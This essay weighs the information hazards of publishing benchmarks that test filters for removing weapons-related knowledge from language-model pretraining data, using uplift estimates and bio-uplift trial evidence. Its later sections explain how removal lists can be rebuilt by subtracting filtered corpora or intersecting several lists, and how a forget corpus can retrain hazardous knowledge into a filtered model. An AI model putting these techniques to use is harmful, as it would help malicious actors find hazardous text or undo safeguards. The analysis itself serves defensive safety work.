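# Information hazards in publishing benchmarks for filtering hazardous pretraining knowledge

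## What a filtering benchmark publishes, and why that may be dangerous

Pretraining is the first stage in building a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer collects an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web, and trains the model to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the ones before it. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests, but it acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pretraining as the stage at which a model's core knowledge forms, and often the one that uses the most computing and data.

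*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most developers use simple rules to remove a small amount of harmful material from their training data, such as pages from particular web addresses or pages with explicit profanity. The developers of Beam, a recent model, removed duplicates, personal data and not-safe-for-work content but left detection tailored to individual harms for later, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

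Filtering for hazardous knowledge is more ambitious. The developer tries to remove text that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems, so that the model never learns it. OpenAI said it filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the pretraining data of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download (Fortune, 2025). Some developers of biological models, which train on genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, do something similar. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the training data of one such model, Evo 2, exclude the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the branch of life that includes humans.

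Letting a model learn everything and suppressing the dangerous knowledge afterwards has not worked well. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) write in *DETER* that further training can rapidly reverse this kind of "unlearning", while filtering the text beforehand holds up better. The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic add in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that it can be hard to eliminate harmful content with existing unlearning methods without impairing other abilities. Filtering can impair them too, since deleting a document about how viruses spread may remove information that is useful to medical students as well as attackers.

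### One pool, one recipe, many filters

A filtering benchmark shows which filter removes the most hazardous knowledge with the least damage to a model's other capabilities. No one can tell this by comparing different models from different developers, because one model may contain less knowledge about weapons due to a better filter, a smaller size, or a shorter training run. The benchmark isolates the filter's effect by holding everything except the data constant.

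*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-developed contest of this form, which tests which training text makes language models more capable and is unrelated to weapons. The contest's pool is a fixed collection of about 200 billion documents (240 trillion tokens) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A participant in the filtering track chooses one of five contest sizes, receives a random portion of the pool to match, and uses a filter to select which documents to keep. Standard code then trains a standard model on those documents and evaluates it on 53 tests, covering areas such as mathematics, textbook knowledge and common-sense reasoning. Participants may not alter the training or test code. Under this fixed recipe, every entry at a given contest size uses the same model size, training length and settings, so a difference in scores should come from the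 data.

The contest offers several model sizes because training is expensive. The smallest model has 412 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and takes about 26 hours to train on a single H100, a high-end AI chip. The largest combination, 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens, takes about 7,300 hours. To check whether small runs predict the results of large ones, Li and colleagues tested ten methods of choosing data at several sizes. Scores at the three smaller sizes correlated with scores at the 6.9-billion-parameter size at 0.84, 0.96 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. A group with little money can therefore do useful work at the smaller sizes.

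This convenience may not carry over to hazardous knowledge. A small model may know so little about a specialised subject that it guesses at the questions whether or not its data was filtered. The effect of a filter may also change with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous text and found that filtering it out became more effective as models grew. An organiser would therefore probably have to pay for some of the larger runs.

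A contest about hazardous knowledge also needs a second set of tests. In DataComp-LM a higher score is better, but here the organiser wants the score for hazardous knowledge to fall while the score for general ability stays the same. A filter that deleted every page mentioning a cell or a molecule would do very well on the first score but not the second. Anthropic, in a post about a related training method, raises the possibility that some dual-use abilities (those with both good and bad uses) are too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

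Chen and colleagues in effect ran a comparison of this kind with very few filters. They gave each document a harmfulness score, removed those above a threshold, and trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text. On four-option questions about hazardous subjects, the unfiltered model answered 33.7% correctly and the filtered one 30.8%. Guessing yields 25%, so filtering reduced the margin above chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant drop. A lower threshold removes more documents, including harmless ones, so a fair comparison has to measure each filter's trade-offs across a range of thresholds.

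One result from Chen and colleagues shows why the organiser must go to the expense of training models. They first graded their classifiers on labelled documents, and the top scorer was a large language model given written instructions on what to flag. But when they added it as a second step to their chosen filter and trained a model on the output, the model's hazardous knowledge rose slightly. They suspect the labelled documents were the problem. No real ones were available, so they had used a language model to write them, and these may not have resembled real web pages closely enough.

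Two projects supply most of the practical experience an organiser can draw on. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security as an indirect measure of hazardous knowledge (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). They wrote the questions to be closely related to dangerous material without containing it, and recent studies, including *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), still use them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on biothreat-related papers. The team released its models and code but withheld the documents its filters had removed.

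### What the organiser is tempted to publish

Research contests run on openness, and for a contest like DataComp-LM openness costs nothing in safety. The best filter that its organisers found was a simple classifier trained to recognise text resembling helpful answers and plain explanations, and nobody is worse off because the public can now detect plain explanations. Carry the same habits over to hazardous text and the organiser ends up with a list of things to release, each with a good use:

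- Labelled documents, above all a forget corpus (a set of documents marked as carrying the knowledge that a model should lack), let participants train a filter and count its mistakes.
- Removal lists, which identify the documents that each filter took out of the pool, let other researchers see where two filters disagree and why.
- Hazard classifiers, trained models that score how likely a document is to carry hazardous knowledge, give newcomers a working filter to improve on.
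- Blocklists, whose terms mark a document for removal or closer review, make a first pass over billions of documents affordable.
- Capability probes with their answers, meaning questions or tasks that test for a particular piece of hazardous knowledge or skill, allow anyone to score a model in the same way.
- Per-question results reveal which subjects a filter missed, which an average would hide.
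- Trained models allow outsiders to study what filtering did, and to try to undo it, without paying for pretraining again.

Most of these tools work equally well for someone seeking hazardous knowledge. A classifier that finds dangerous documents so that a developer can discard them will also find them for someone who wants to read them.

### Four kinds of information hazard

The usual name for this sort of danger, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sets aside the harm that false information can do. He classifies these hazards partly by the form in which the information spreads, and four of the forms are relevant to a benchmark. A school exam gives a harmless example of each.

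A data hazard comes from specific details. An exam's answer sheet is an example, because a pupil who has it needs nothing else to pass. In a benchmark, the closest equivalents are the labelled documents and the answers to the probes.

An idea hazard is an idea that can enable harm even when shared without details. For example, a capable pupil who hears that the teacher reuses questions from old papers can work out the rest. A blocklist or a list of test topics might create this hazard if it revealed that specialists regard some little-known technique as a route to a weapon, even without explaining the technique.

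An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that was already available. For example, pupils may ignore the old exam papers in a school library until a notice forbids them to consult the one from 2019. Bostrom argues that public information can be hazardous in this way because there are countless ways of doing harm, and an adversary must search widely to find the potent ones. Whoever singles them out has done part of that search. Organisers are most likely to overlook this hazard because the pool consists of public web pages, which they may assume hold no secrets. A removal list makes no new text public, but it may greatly reduce how much of a pool of 200 billion documents an adversary has to read.

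A template hazard arises from spreading a way of doing things that others can copy. For example, a younger pupil might watch an older one organise a cheating ring, with one person to photograph the exam paper and another to solve it, and then set up her own. Bostrom's examples are role models and the internal processes of firms, so the term applies only loosely to a benchmark. The most likely case is instructions for labelling documents. If experts write down, step by step, how they tell a dangerous paper from a harmless one, a reader could learn to judge papers outside the pool in the same way.

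Secrecy also has risks. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the hidden information is valuable. An organiser who withholds documents to avoid a data hazard creates an attention hazard by naming their subject and announcing that they were too dangerous to release.

### Why the organiser cannot simply withhold everything

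Comparing filtering methods requires shared materials, but these materials describe the knowledge that the organiser wants to keep from spreading. Li and colleagues, who made WMDP, complain that private tests limit scientific inquiry into measuring and reducing misuse, but they also hold that a dataset built directly from sensitive information would make malicious actors more capable.

The harm from sharing nothing is already visible. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what the large developers had disclosed about filtering harmful content and found no precise account of what any of them had removed, how, how much, or how they had judged the results. Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining because of competition and copyright worries, and that public pretraining research is rare because it is slow and expensive. The synthetic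 documents that may have misled Chen and colleagues are a small example of the harm, and Chen's company has far more resources than most entrants to a public contest would have. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unsolved the problem of making filters cheaper while catching more dangerous text and less harmless text.

DataComp-LM illustrates the risk of ordinary sharing rules. Li and colleagues ask that the dataset behind each entry, or working code that reproduces it, be freely available; they may accept an entry that does not comply, but they mark it on the leaderboard. If a benchmark for filtering hazardous text copied these rules, it would reveal which text was removed, even though it released only clean data and software. Anyone with the public pool could recover the removed text by subtracting the filtered dataset from the pool, or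 by running the code on the pool and keeping what the filter rejects.

None of this settles how bad such a release would be. To call something an information hazard is to say that it could contribute to harm, and a great many things could. The size of the contribution is what people in the field call uplift: the increase in a malicious actor's chance of success compared with what that actor could do without the release. Put as a subtraction,

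uplift = P(success with the release) − P(success without it),

and the second term is the one that is easy to forget. O'Brien and colleagues apply the same reasoning to models that can search the web. If the dangerous passage turns up in a search, then the person could have run that search without the model, and the model has probably added little. A forget corpus drawn from open journals would, on this reasoning, offer little to a trained virologist who already reads those journals. It might offer rather more to a novice who does not know which ones to open.

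## Estimating how much a release would help a malicious actor

Nobody can look up the two probabilities in that subtraction, but an organiser can break the estimate into smaller questions, some of which have partial answers. People who disagree about a release can then at least find out which answer they disagree about.

### Building the estimate

How much a release would help a malicious actor depends on who the actor is. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, note that the same information can be dangerous if a hostile state has it but harmless if a would-be bioterrorist does. Even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to something like a state, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. An organiser should therefore make separate estimates for at least two hypothetical people, perhaps a trained biologist and a novice.

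Estimating how much a release would help a malicious actor requires knowing what that actor can already do with chatbots, as well as with search engines and libraries. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on hard biology problems, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining information relevant to misuse, despite the language models' safeguards.

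The organiser then has to work out which step the release would make easier, and whether that step was holding the actor back. A forget corpus saves someone the work of finding and sorting documents, but it doesn't supply equipment or practice in using that equipment. Lewis and colleagues compare this to a puzzle, in which a piece is less hazardous while many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous.

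For one type of actor, and a release that helps with one step, the estimate is

expected extra attacks = N × R × (q₁ − q₀).

- N is the number of people of this type who would try to cause harm over some period, say ten years, and would use the release if it existed.
- q₀ is the chance that such a person gets past the step in question without the release.
- q₁ is the same chance with the release.
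- R is the chance that the person gets past every other step.

The uplift for one person is R × (q₁ − q₀). If R is tiny, even a large improvement in the one step produces few extra attacks, which is the puzzle argument in symbols.

To estimate the harm from attacks, the organiser multiplies the figure for each type of actor by H, the harm one attack would do, and adds up the results. The organiser then compares this total with B, the harm that the release would prevent by helping defenders, mainly through better filters. Publishing makes sense only if B is larger than this total.

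### An invented example

Suppose an organiser is deciding whether to publish a forget corpus. The numbers below are made up, and a real organiser would have to justify each one.

| Actor | N | q₀ | q₁ | R | Expected extra attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 100 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| Trained biologist | 5 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The corpus doubles a novice's chance of assembling the right reading, but novices nearly always fail at something else. The biologist could have assembled it without the corpus. Together, the novices and the biologist account for an expected 0.004 extra attacks per release, or four for every thousand releases like this one. If we assume for simplicity that every attack does the same harm, and that better filters would prevent 0.002 attacks, publishing does twice as much harm as good.

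A colleague objects that any chatbot will find most of these documents for a novice, so q₀ should be 0.55. Changing this one guess about what novices can already do lowers their figure to 0.0005 and the total to 0.0015, which reverses the decision in favor of publishing.

Publishing may be a mistake even if it would prevent more attacks than it causes. Suppose that sharing the corpus only with vetted researchers would preserve four fifths of the benefit and cause a twentieth of the harm. Restricted sharing would then prevent about 0.0015 more attacks than it causes, compared with 0.0005 for open publication. Publication should therefore be compared with the best alternative, which is rarely withholding everything.

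The example also leaves out how unsure the organiser should be. If the best guess of R for novices is 1 in 10,000 but there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 900, and the novices' original 0.003 becomes 0.033. An organiser who uses only best guesses will miss this. Lewis and colleagues argue qualitatively that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. The average for B should likewise include any small chance that a shared corpus would lead to a filter that every developer of open-weight models adopts.

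The assumption that every attack does equal harm is probably false, because a trained biologist might do far more damage than a novice. If H were ten times larger for the biologist, the second row of the table would outweigh the first, and the organiser would have spent most of the discussion on the less important actor.

### Three kinds of uplift

A release can help someone find material faster. The size of the speedup depends on enrichment, which is how many times more common hazardous documents are in the released set than in the pool. One detail in Zhang and colleagues' study suggests that finding the right document can be a large part of the work. For one difficult task, they gave the novices the published paper the task was based on. They think this probably shrank the measured gap between people with and without chatbots, because the novices started with the key resource, but they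 did not measure by how much.

A release can also teach someone what experts consider important. A reader can learn this from the labels without opening the documents. For example, according to Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme. In the equation, this kind of help may raise N as well as q₁, since some people will try only once they believe that a method is worth trying. It is also the hardest kind to estimate, because nobody knows how many people have not yet had the idea.

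Finally, an adversary can train a model on the collected material. O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining, concede that this is not very much. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They suspect that the main obstacle will be getting good training data. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, though they cover fairly harmless proxy material. A dataset of truly hazardous text might also demand expertise that is much harder to obtain, and an organiser who publishes one saves the adversary from having to make it.

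The adversary may not need to retrain a model, since O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information provided in context. It is unclear how much a better dataset would help. They say the relationship between the effort spent on such a dataset and the effect of training on it is not well understood.

A filtering benchmark's forget corpus becomes more dangerous as the benchmark succeeds. The corpus has little value as training data as long as every open-weight model already contains the information in it. Once filters work well, models will lack that information, and a malicious actor could use the corpus to train it back in.

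### If the text is already public

The usual argument for publishing is that an adversary can already read everything in the pool. Lewis and colleagues accept the principle behind this argument, writing that information is highly hazardous only if it adds significantly to what people could do with widely available information. If it does not, then even if the subject is frightening, q₁ and q₀ are the same and the extra harm is zero.

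How much a release would help malicious actors depends on who they are. Lewis and colleagues distinguish between facing a few sophisticated adversaries and facing many unsophisticated ones. Defenders facing a few sophisticated adversaries can share facts that are easy to discover, because the adversaries either know them already or soon will. Publicising even an easy discovery is risky when there are many unsophisticated adversaries, because many of them would never have made it on their own.

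*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) describes a case where publicity made public knowledge more hazardous. Researchers assembled horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA and published their methods. Esvelt grants that this was hardly a secret to synthetic biologists, who had already built much larger genomes. But most people would not have seen what that work implied for dangerous viruses, and the news coverage explained it to them.

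He has the same worry about citations. He writes that each link to hazardous material contributes to a "tragedy of the commons", in which many small, individually reasonable acts ruin something everyone shares, even though linking to material that is already public may seem nearly harmless. In the same article, he mentions some hazardous material on the internet and deliberately omits references to it.

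Esvelt does not put a number on any of this, and taken literally the argument proves too much. Every textbook makes something easier to find. If one more link does almost no harm, then a modest benefit should be enough to justify it. His argument is considerably stronger against a forget corpus, though, because a corpus is thousands of links at once, with the irrelevant ones removed. (The WMDP biology corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used contains 24,453 documents.)

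The argument that the material is already public is strongest against the concern that a specialist will learn new facts. It is much weaker against Bostrom's concern about attention hazards, because a benchmark built from public text still adds a new selection and new labels.

Esvelt points out that it takes only one well-meaning scientist to release a hazard that nobody can take back, whereas an organiser who withholds something this year can still publish it next year. Lewis and colleagues add that information can become more hazardous as techniques get cheaper. The organiser should therefore estimate R for the years in which people will still have copies of the corpus, as well as for the day of release.

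### Is written knowledge the bottleneck?

All of this matters less if would-be attackers mostly fail for reasons unrelated to what they can read. Biologists often make this point. In the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, says that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Someone has to work out why an experiment failed and how to fix the next one. This kind of know-how, which is hard to write down, is usually called tacit knowledge.

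*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial relevant to this question. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the web and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the web. All participants worked in an equipped laboratory and received no protocols or technical teaching.

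Only four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The team then pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that chatbots multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, and even a small negative one, but it makes a very large effect unlikely. People with chatbots also tended to get further before they stopped, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

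For a benchmark organiser, the group without chatbots may be the more interesting one. They had the open web, a stocked laboratory, a clear list of goals and about 150 hours, yet 93% of them did not complete the core tasks, so public text was not enough for them. The remaining question is whether they lacked manual skill or failed to find and understand the right text.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that chatbots help with understanding. Their tasks took place entirely on computers, and novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the web (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with chatbots also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. So a chatbot that greatly improves written answers may make little difference to finished laboratory work, as one would expect if q₁ − q₀ were large and R small.

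Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, complicate that explanation. With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think tank RAND, they re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the Hong trial. One task included a step that needed no manual skill, which was choosing the right starting materials from a list. In the original count, 56 people in the chatbot group chose correctly and 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that the other 44 had failed at the bench. But the notebooks showed that many had asked for both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and the right method. The 12 who completed the task were 41% of that group, compared with 21% in the original count.

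Nobody can know whether the people with the wrong materials would have failed even with the right ones. But much of what looked like clumsiness was due to bad information. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the chatbots frequently gave incorrect advice, and they report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

Manual skill may be less of a barrier too. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also from SecureBio, argues that people group together skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years, and it claims that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basics. It cites the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems, though those students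 usually have teachers and teammates, whom a lone attacker would lack. The Hong trial offers some support for the argument, because 55% of the people without chatbots succeeded at growing cells, a task that the team had expected to be hard for beginners.

This evidence suggests that written knowledge is one bottleneck among several, and that its importance is changing. Better chatbots raise q₀, because they can find and explain documents without a benchmark, so a release adds less. They also raise R by helping with the remaining steps, which increases the effect of whatever the release does add. In the invented example, raising q₀ from 0.30 to 0.55 cut the novices' figure by a factor of six, and a sixfold rise in R would reverse that. Anyone who cites progress in AI as a reason to publish, or not to, should say which effect they expect to be larger.

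### What the trials leave open

No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public yet. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case, because models and people's skill in using them keep improving. They also left out some hard parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

Even if the trial were repeated perfectly with today's models, an organiser could not use the results to decide whether to publish a forget corpus. Both groups could search the web and neither had a collection sorted by experts, so the trial did not compare having a corpus with not having one. Every participant also received the same list of tasks, so the trial could not measure what people gain from learning which topics worry experts. Nobody trained a model on hazardous text. The trial is therefore mainly evidence about R and about how much a general-purpose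 chatbot adds to a search engine.

A closer test would give one randomly chosen group a sorted reading list on a harmless but difficult laboratory subject, and the other group only the web. It would need more participants than the Hong trial, or easier tasks, so that each group had more than a handful of successes.

Estimating the risk of an attack from performance on laboratory tasks requires another inference. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future trial found that chatbots multiplied novices' success by five. The forecasters associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This seems sensible, since most of the obstacles a skilled person would face in carrying out an attack lie outside the laboratory.

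But such forecasts deserve some suspicion. Before the results of the Hong trial came out, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the people without chatbots and 27% of those with them would complete the core tasks. They were wrong about both how hard the work was and how much chatbots would help. An organiser who estimates q₀, q₁ and R by polling experts should expect errors of similar size, and should check whether such errors would change the decision.

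### What withholding costs

Caution also has drawbacks, which belong in B. Lewis and colleagues describe how researchers in 2013 reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin. Believing that no existing antitoxin worked against it, they published their findings without its genetic sequence. This made the toxin harder for an attacker to obtain, but it also kept most other groups from working on a treatment and made the danger harder to assess. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the original claims about how different the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins worked against it.

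The same could happen with a forget corpus. If annotators mislabel documents, for instance by marking ordinary vaccine research as hazardous, every filter trained on the labels will delete the wrong documents, and outsiders who cannot see the labels will struggle to notice.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that developers were silent about their filtering methods, so outsiders could not tell whose worked better or learn from those that had failed. Developers publish new documentation with every model, so an organiser should check whether this is still true before relying on it. Much of that silence is hard to justify on safety grounds. O'Brien and colleagues report that their stronger filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining, and they describe how they tested the resulting models, but they did not release the removed documents. The percentage is of almost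 no use to an attacker, but other researchers can use it to judge how imprecise the filter was.

Withholding a corpus prevents some copies from spreading, but it also leads to duplicated work and may cause other groups to create new hazardous collections. O'Brien and colleagues drew their filter's blocklist from a biology corpus that the WMDP team had shared with researchers who registered for it. Without that corpus, they would have had to pay experts to assemble another. If ten groups each do this, the field pays for the same work ten times and ends up with ten collections of hazardous text on separate servers, any of which might leak.

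## Publishing labelled documents and lists of removed text

If one of those collections leaked, it would mainly reveal which documents are hazardous, since most of the text would already be public. Suppose that one document in a thousand in the pool is hazardous. Someone who opens documents at random will go through about a thousand to find a hazardous one, and a novice may not recognise it. Someone with a list that experts have labelled can open only the hazardous documents.

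A list of removed documents also shows readers where to find hazardous text, and it is cheaper to produce than a set of expert-labelled documents because software chooses what to remove. The software also removes some harmless documents, and the danger of publishing the list depends largely on how many of these it contains.

### How much sorting a removal list does

Enrichment measures this. Let the pool contain M documents, of which a share p is hazardous. The filter removes a share f of the pool, so the removal list is f × M documents long. The filter's recall, r, is the share of the hazardous documents that it catches, so r × p × M of the documents on the list are hazardous. Dividing one by the other gives

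share of the list that is hazardous = (r × p × M) ÷ (f × M) = r × p ÷ f.

Enrichment compares this share with p, the share in the pool:

enrichment = (r × p ÷ f) ÷ p = r ÷ f.

The p cancels out, which helps because nobody knows how much of the web is hazardous. A filter can catch at most all of the hazardous documents, so r is at most 1 and enrichment is at most 1 ÷ f. Anyone who knows what share of the pool a filter removed can therefore calculate this maximum.

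In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues report this share for several filters run on a pool of about 410 million documents. Their strong filter rejected every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. It removed 8.42% of the documents, so its enrichment is at most 1 ÷ 0.0842, or about 12. Their narrowest filter also used a classifier and removed only 0.94%, so its enrichment could be as high as 106. If one document in a thousand is hazardous, a reader of the strong filter's list would have to open at least 84 documents, on average, to find a hazardous one. A reader of the narrowest filter's list might need to open only nine.

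The true figures are lower, though it is hard to say by how much. The blocklist caught about 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, and at that rate the strong filter's enrichment would be 11.6. But most of the test set was scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and the team did not measure accuracy on the pool itself because labelling enough of it would have taken too much work.

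The evidence for the narrowest filter is only indirect. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page that accompanies one of the released models, gives average scores on two versions of the WMDP biology questions. The unfiltered model scored 39.66%, the model trained with the narrowest filter 33.70%, and the model trained with the strong filter 29.90%. The narrowest filter produced about 61% of the strong filter's drop while removing a ninth as many pretraining documents. This comparison is a rough guide, because scores do not fall in proportion to the hazardous documents removed and the team also filtered a later stage of training. Still, it suggests that a good part of the relevant text was in the 0.94% of documents that the narrowest filter removed.

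More precise filters produce more sensitive removal lists. If one document in a thousand in a pool is hazardous, a perfect filter would remove 0.1% of the documents, with an enrichment of 1,000. Its removal list would be a forget corpus far larger than any that an expert team has labelled by hand. A benchmark that rewards entrants for sparing harmless text will push them towards more precise filters, so an organiser who published removal lists safely in the first year could not assume that it would be safe in the third.

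However, the uplift from this enrichment should be judged against what a person could find with a search engine, since hardly anyone looks for hazardous text by opening web pages at random. The strong filter is little more than a keyword search, so its list would add little for someone who already knows the right keywords, though it would add more for someone who doesn't.

The lists are also very long. The strong filter removed about 34.5 million documents, and the narrowest filter removed about 3.9 million. One person reading a document a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take about 32 years to read the shorter list. Anyone who wanted to use it would have to search it, run another classifier over it, or compare it with another list.

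### Recovering a list by subtraction

An organiser who publishes a filtered corpus can reveal the removal list without meaning to, because anyone with the public pool can compare the two and find the missing documents. The comparison takes a few lines of code if the documents have identifiers, and if they do not, the text itself can serve as the identifier. Publishing the output of a filter that works on single tokens instead of whole documents, such as Rathi and Radford's, would reveal even more. If the filter had cut the hazardous words, comparing its output with the original would identify the exact sentences that contained them.

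O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem, at least in their collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The collection includes the original pretraining mix, with about 410 million documents, and the original mix for the later stage of training, with 89 million. Its notes describe both as "not filtered", and it lists no filtered version of either, so readers can't compare versions there to find the removed text.

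The paper explains that "in an abundance of caution" the team did not release its "dataset of filtered pretraining data". That phrase could mean the text the filters kept or the text they removed. The ambiguity makes no difference because the pool is public, so anyone with one set could compare it with the pool to recover the other.

The team released its filtering code, which is not enough on its own to reproduce the removal list. Anyone who also had the full blocklist could run the strong filter over the public pool and rebuild the list of documents it removed. For the narrower filters, they would also need the trained classifier. Withholding the documents therefore protects them only while the blocklist and classifier also stay private.

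An organiser who wants to release a filtered corpus might try to hide the hazardous removals among harmless ones. If the narrowest filter removes its 0.94% and the organiser then deletes another 10% of the pool at random, most of the missing documents are random ones, and the ceiling on enrichment falls from 106 to about 9. The extra deletions would probably do little harm to the model. EleutherAI reports that the strong filter, which removed nearly as much, lowered the average on four tests of general ability only from 56.05% to 55.53%.

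But this works only once. If the organiser releases three versions of the corpus and deletes a fresh random 10% each time, only about one document in a thousand will be missing from all three by chance. Nearly all the documents missing from all three will then have been removed by the filter, and the ceiling rises back to about 96. To prevent this, the organiser would have to delete the same random documents every time and make sure no other release contained a list of them.

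### What several lists reveal together

The same method works with different filters, and a contest produces many of them. Suppose 0.1% of a pool of 400 million documents are hazardous, and each filter catches 80% of the hazardous documents and wrongly removes 8% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that the filters make their mistakes independently, so one filter's decision on a harmless document doesn't help predict another's.

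| Documents that appear on | Hazardous | Harmless | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| one filter's list | 320,000 | 32.0 million | 1% |
| two filters' lists | 256,000 | 2.6 million | 9% |
| all three lists | 205,000 | 205,000 | 50% |

Half of the documents that appear on all three lists are hazardous, even though each list on its own is about 99% harmless. An organiser who reviewed the lists one at a time might reasonably approve all three. The hazardous share rises quickly because matching against each additional list keeps 80% of the hazardous documents but only 8% of the harmless ones. The reader loses some hazardous documents this way, but the 205,000 that remain are more than anyone needs.

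Real filters don't make independent mistakes. Entrants would train them on the same labelled documents and borrow one another's blocklists. The same pages would also be hard for different filters to classify. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed a random sample of what their filters had removed and found that non-technical pages about Covid-19 were a common source of false positives. Any filter that relies on the vocabulary of disease is likely to misclassify such pages.

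Shared mistakes greatly reduce the share of the overlap that is hazardous. If a quarter of each filter's false positives were pages that all three wrongly flag, only about 2.5% of the overlap would be hazardous. If one in a hundred were, the share would still fall from 50% to roughly 28%. The filters may also tend to catch the same hazardous documents, which would raise the share, but only from 50% to 61% even if all three caught exactly the same ones. For practical purposes, 50% is an upper bound for three filters of this quality, and the true figure could be far lower.

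An organiser can estimate what share of the overlap between lists is hazardous before releasing anything, by having experts privately label a few hundred documents drawn at random from it. Repeating this as entries arrive would make sense. With twenty lists, a reader could rank every document by the number of filters that removed it, and this ranking may well be better than the best single entry.

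Lists from a single filter can have the same effect if the organiser tests it at several thresholds, because each threshold produces its own removal list. Someone who had all the lists could see which documents the filter removed even at its most lenient setting and which it removed only at its most aggressive. This would give them a rough version of the filter's score for each document, and they could start with the documents it scored as most hazardous.

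Because the danger lies in the combination, the organiser can't prevent it just by keeping its own copies private. Entrants will want to publish their filtered datasets with their papers. The contest's rules would have to cover this, since an entrant who looks only at their own list will find it 99% harmless and may not notice the danger.

### A forget corpus as training material

So far the reader has been a person. A language model can read the same documents, even if there are thousands of them.

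O'Brien and colleagues used the WMDP biology forget corpus to test whether their filtered models could learn what the filters had removed from their training data. They trained each model on the whole corpus twice, for 305 million tokens in total. This was a demanding test because, they explain, the WMDP team had written its exam questions from the same body of papers. Every model's score rose, but the filtered models still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered baseline.

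A comparison run shows how much depended on the corpus. The team trained the models in the same way on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not improve. More training was of no use to an attacker without the right documents. (Models that the team had protected with a suppression method after pretraining, instead of by filtering, quickly lost their protection even on the Wikipedia text.)

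A training run took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or 34 chip-hours, whereas pretraining one of the models took roughly 15,600. The computing required would therefore hardly slow an attacker who starts from a released model. But a published forget corpus would spare the attacker the cost of collecting good data, which the team puts at potentially tens of thousands of dollars.

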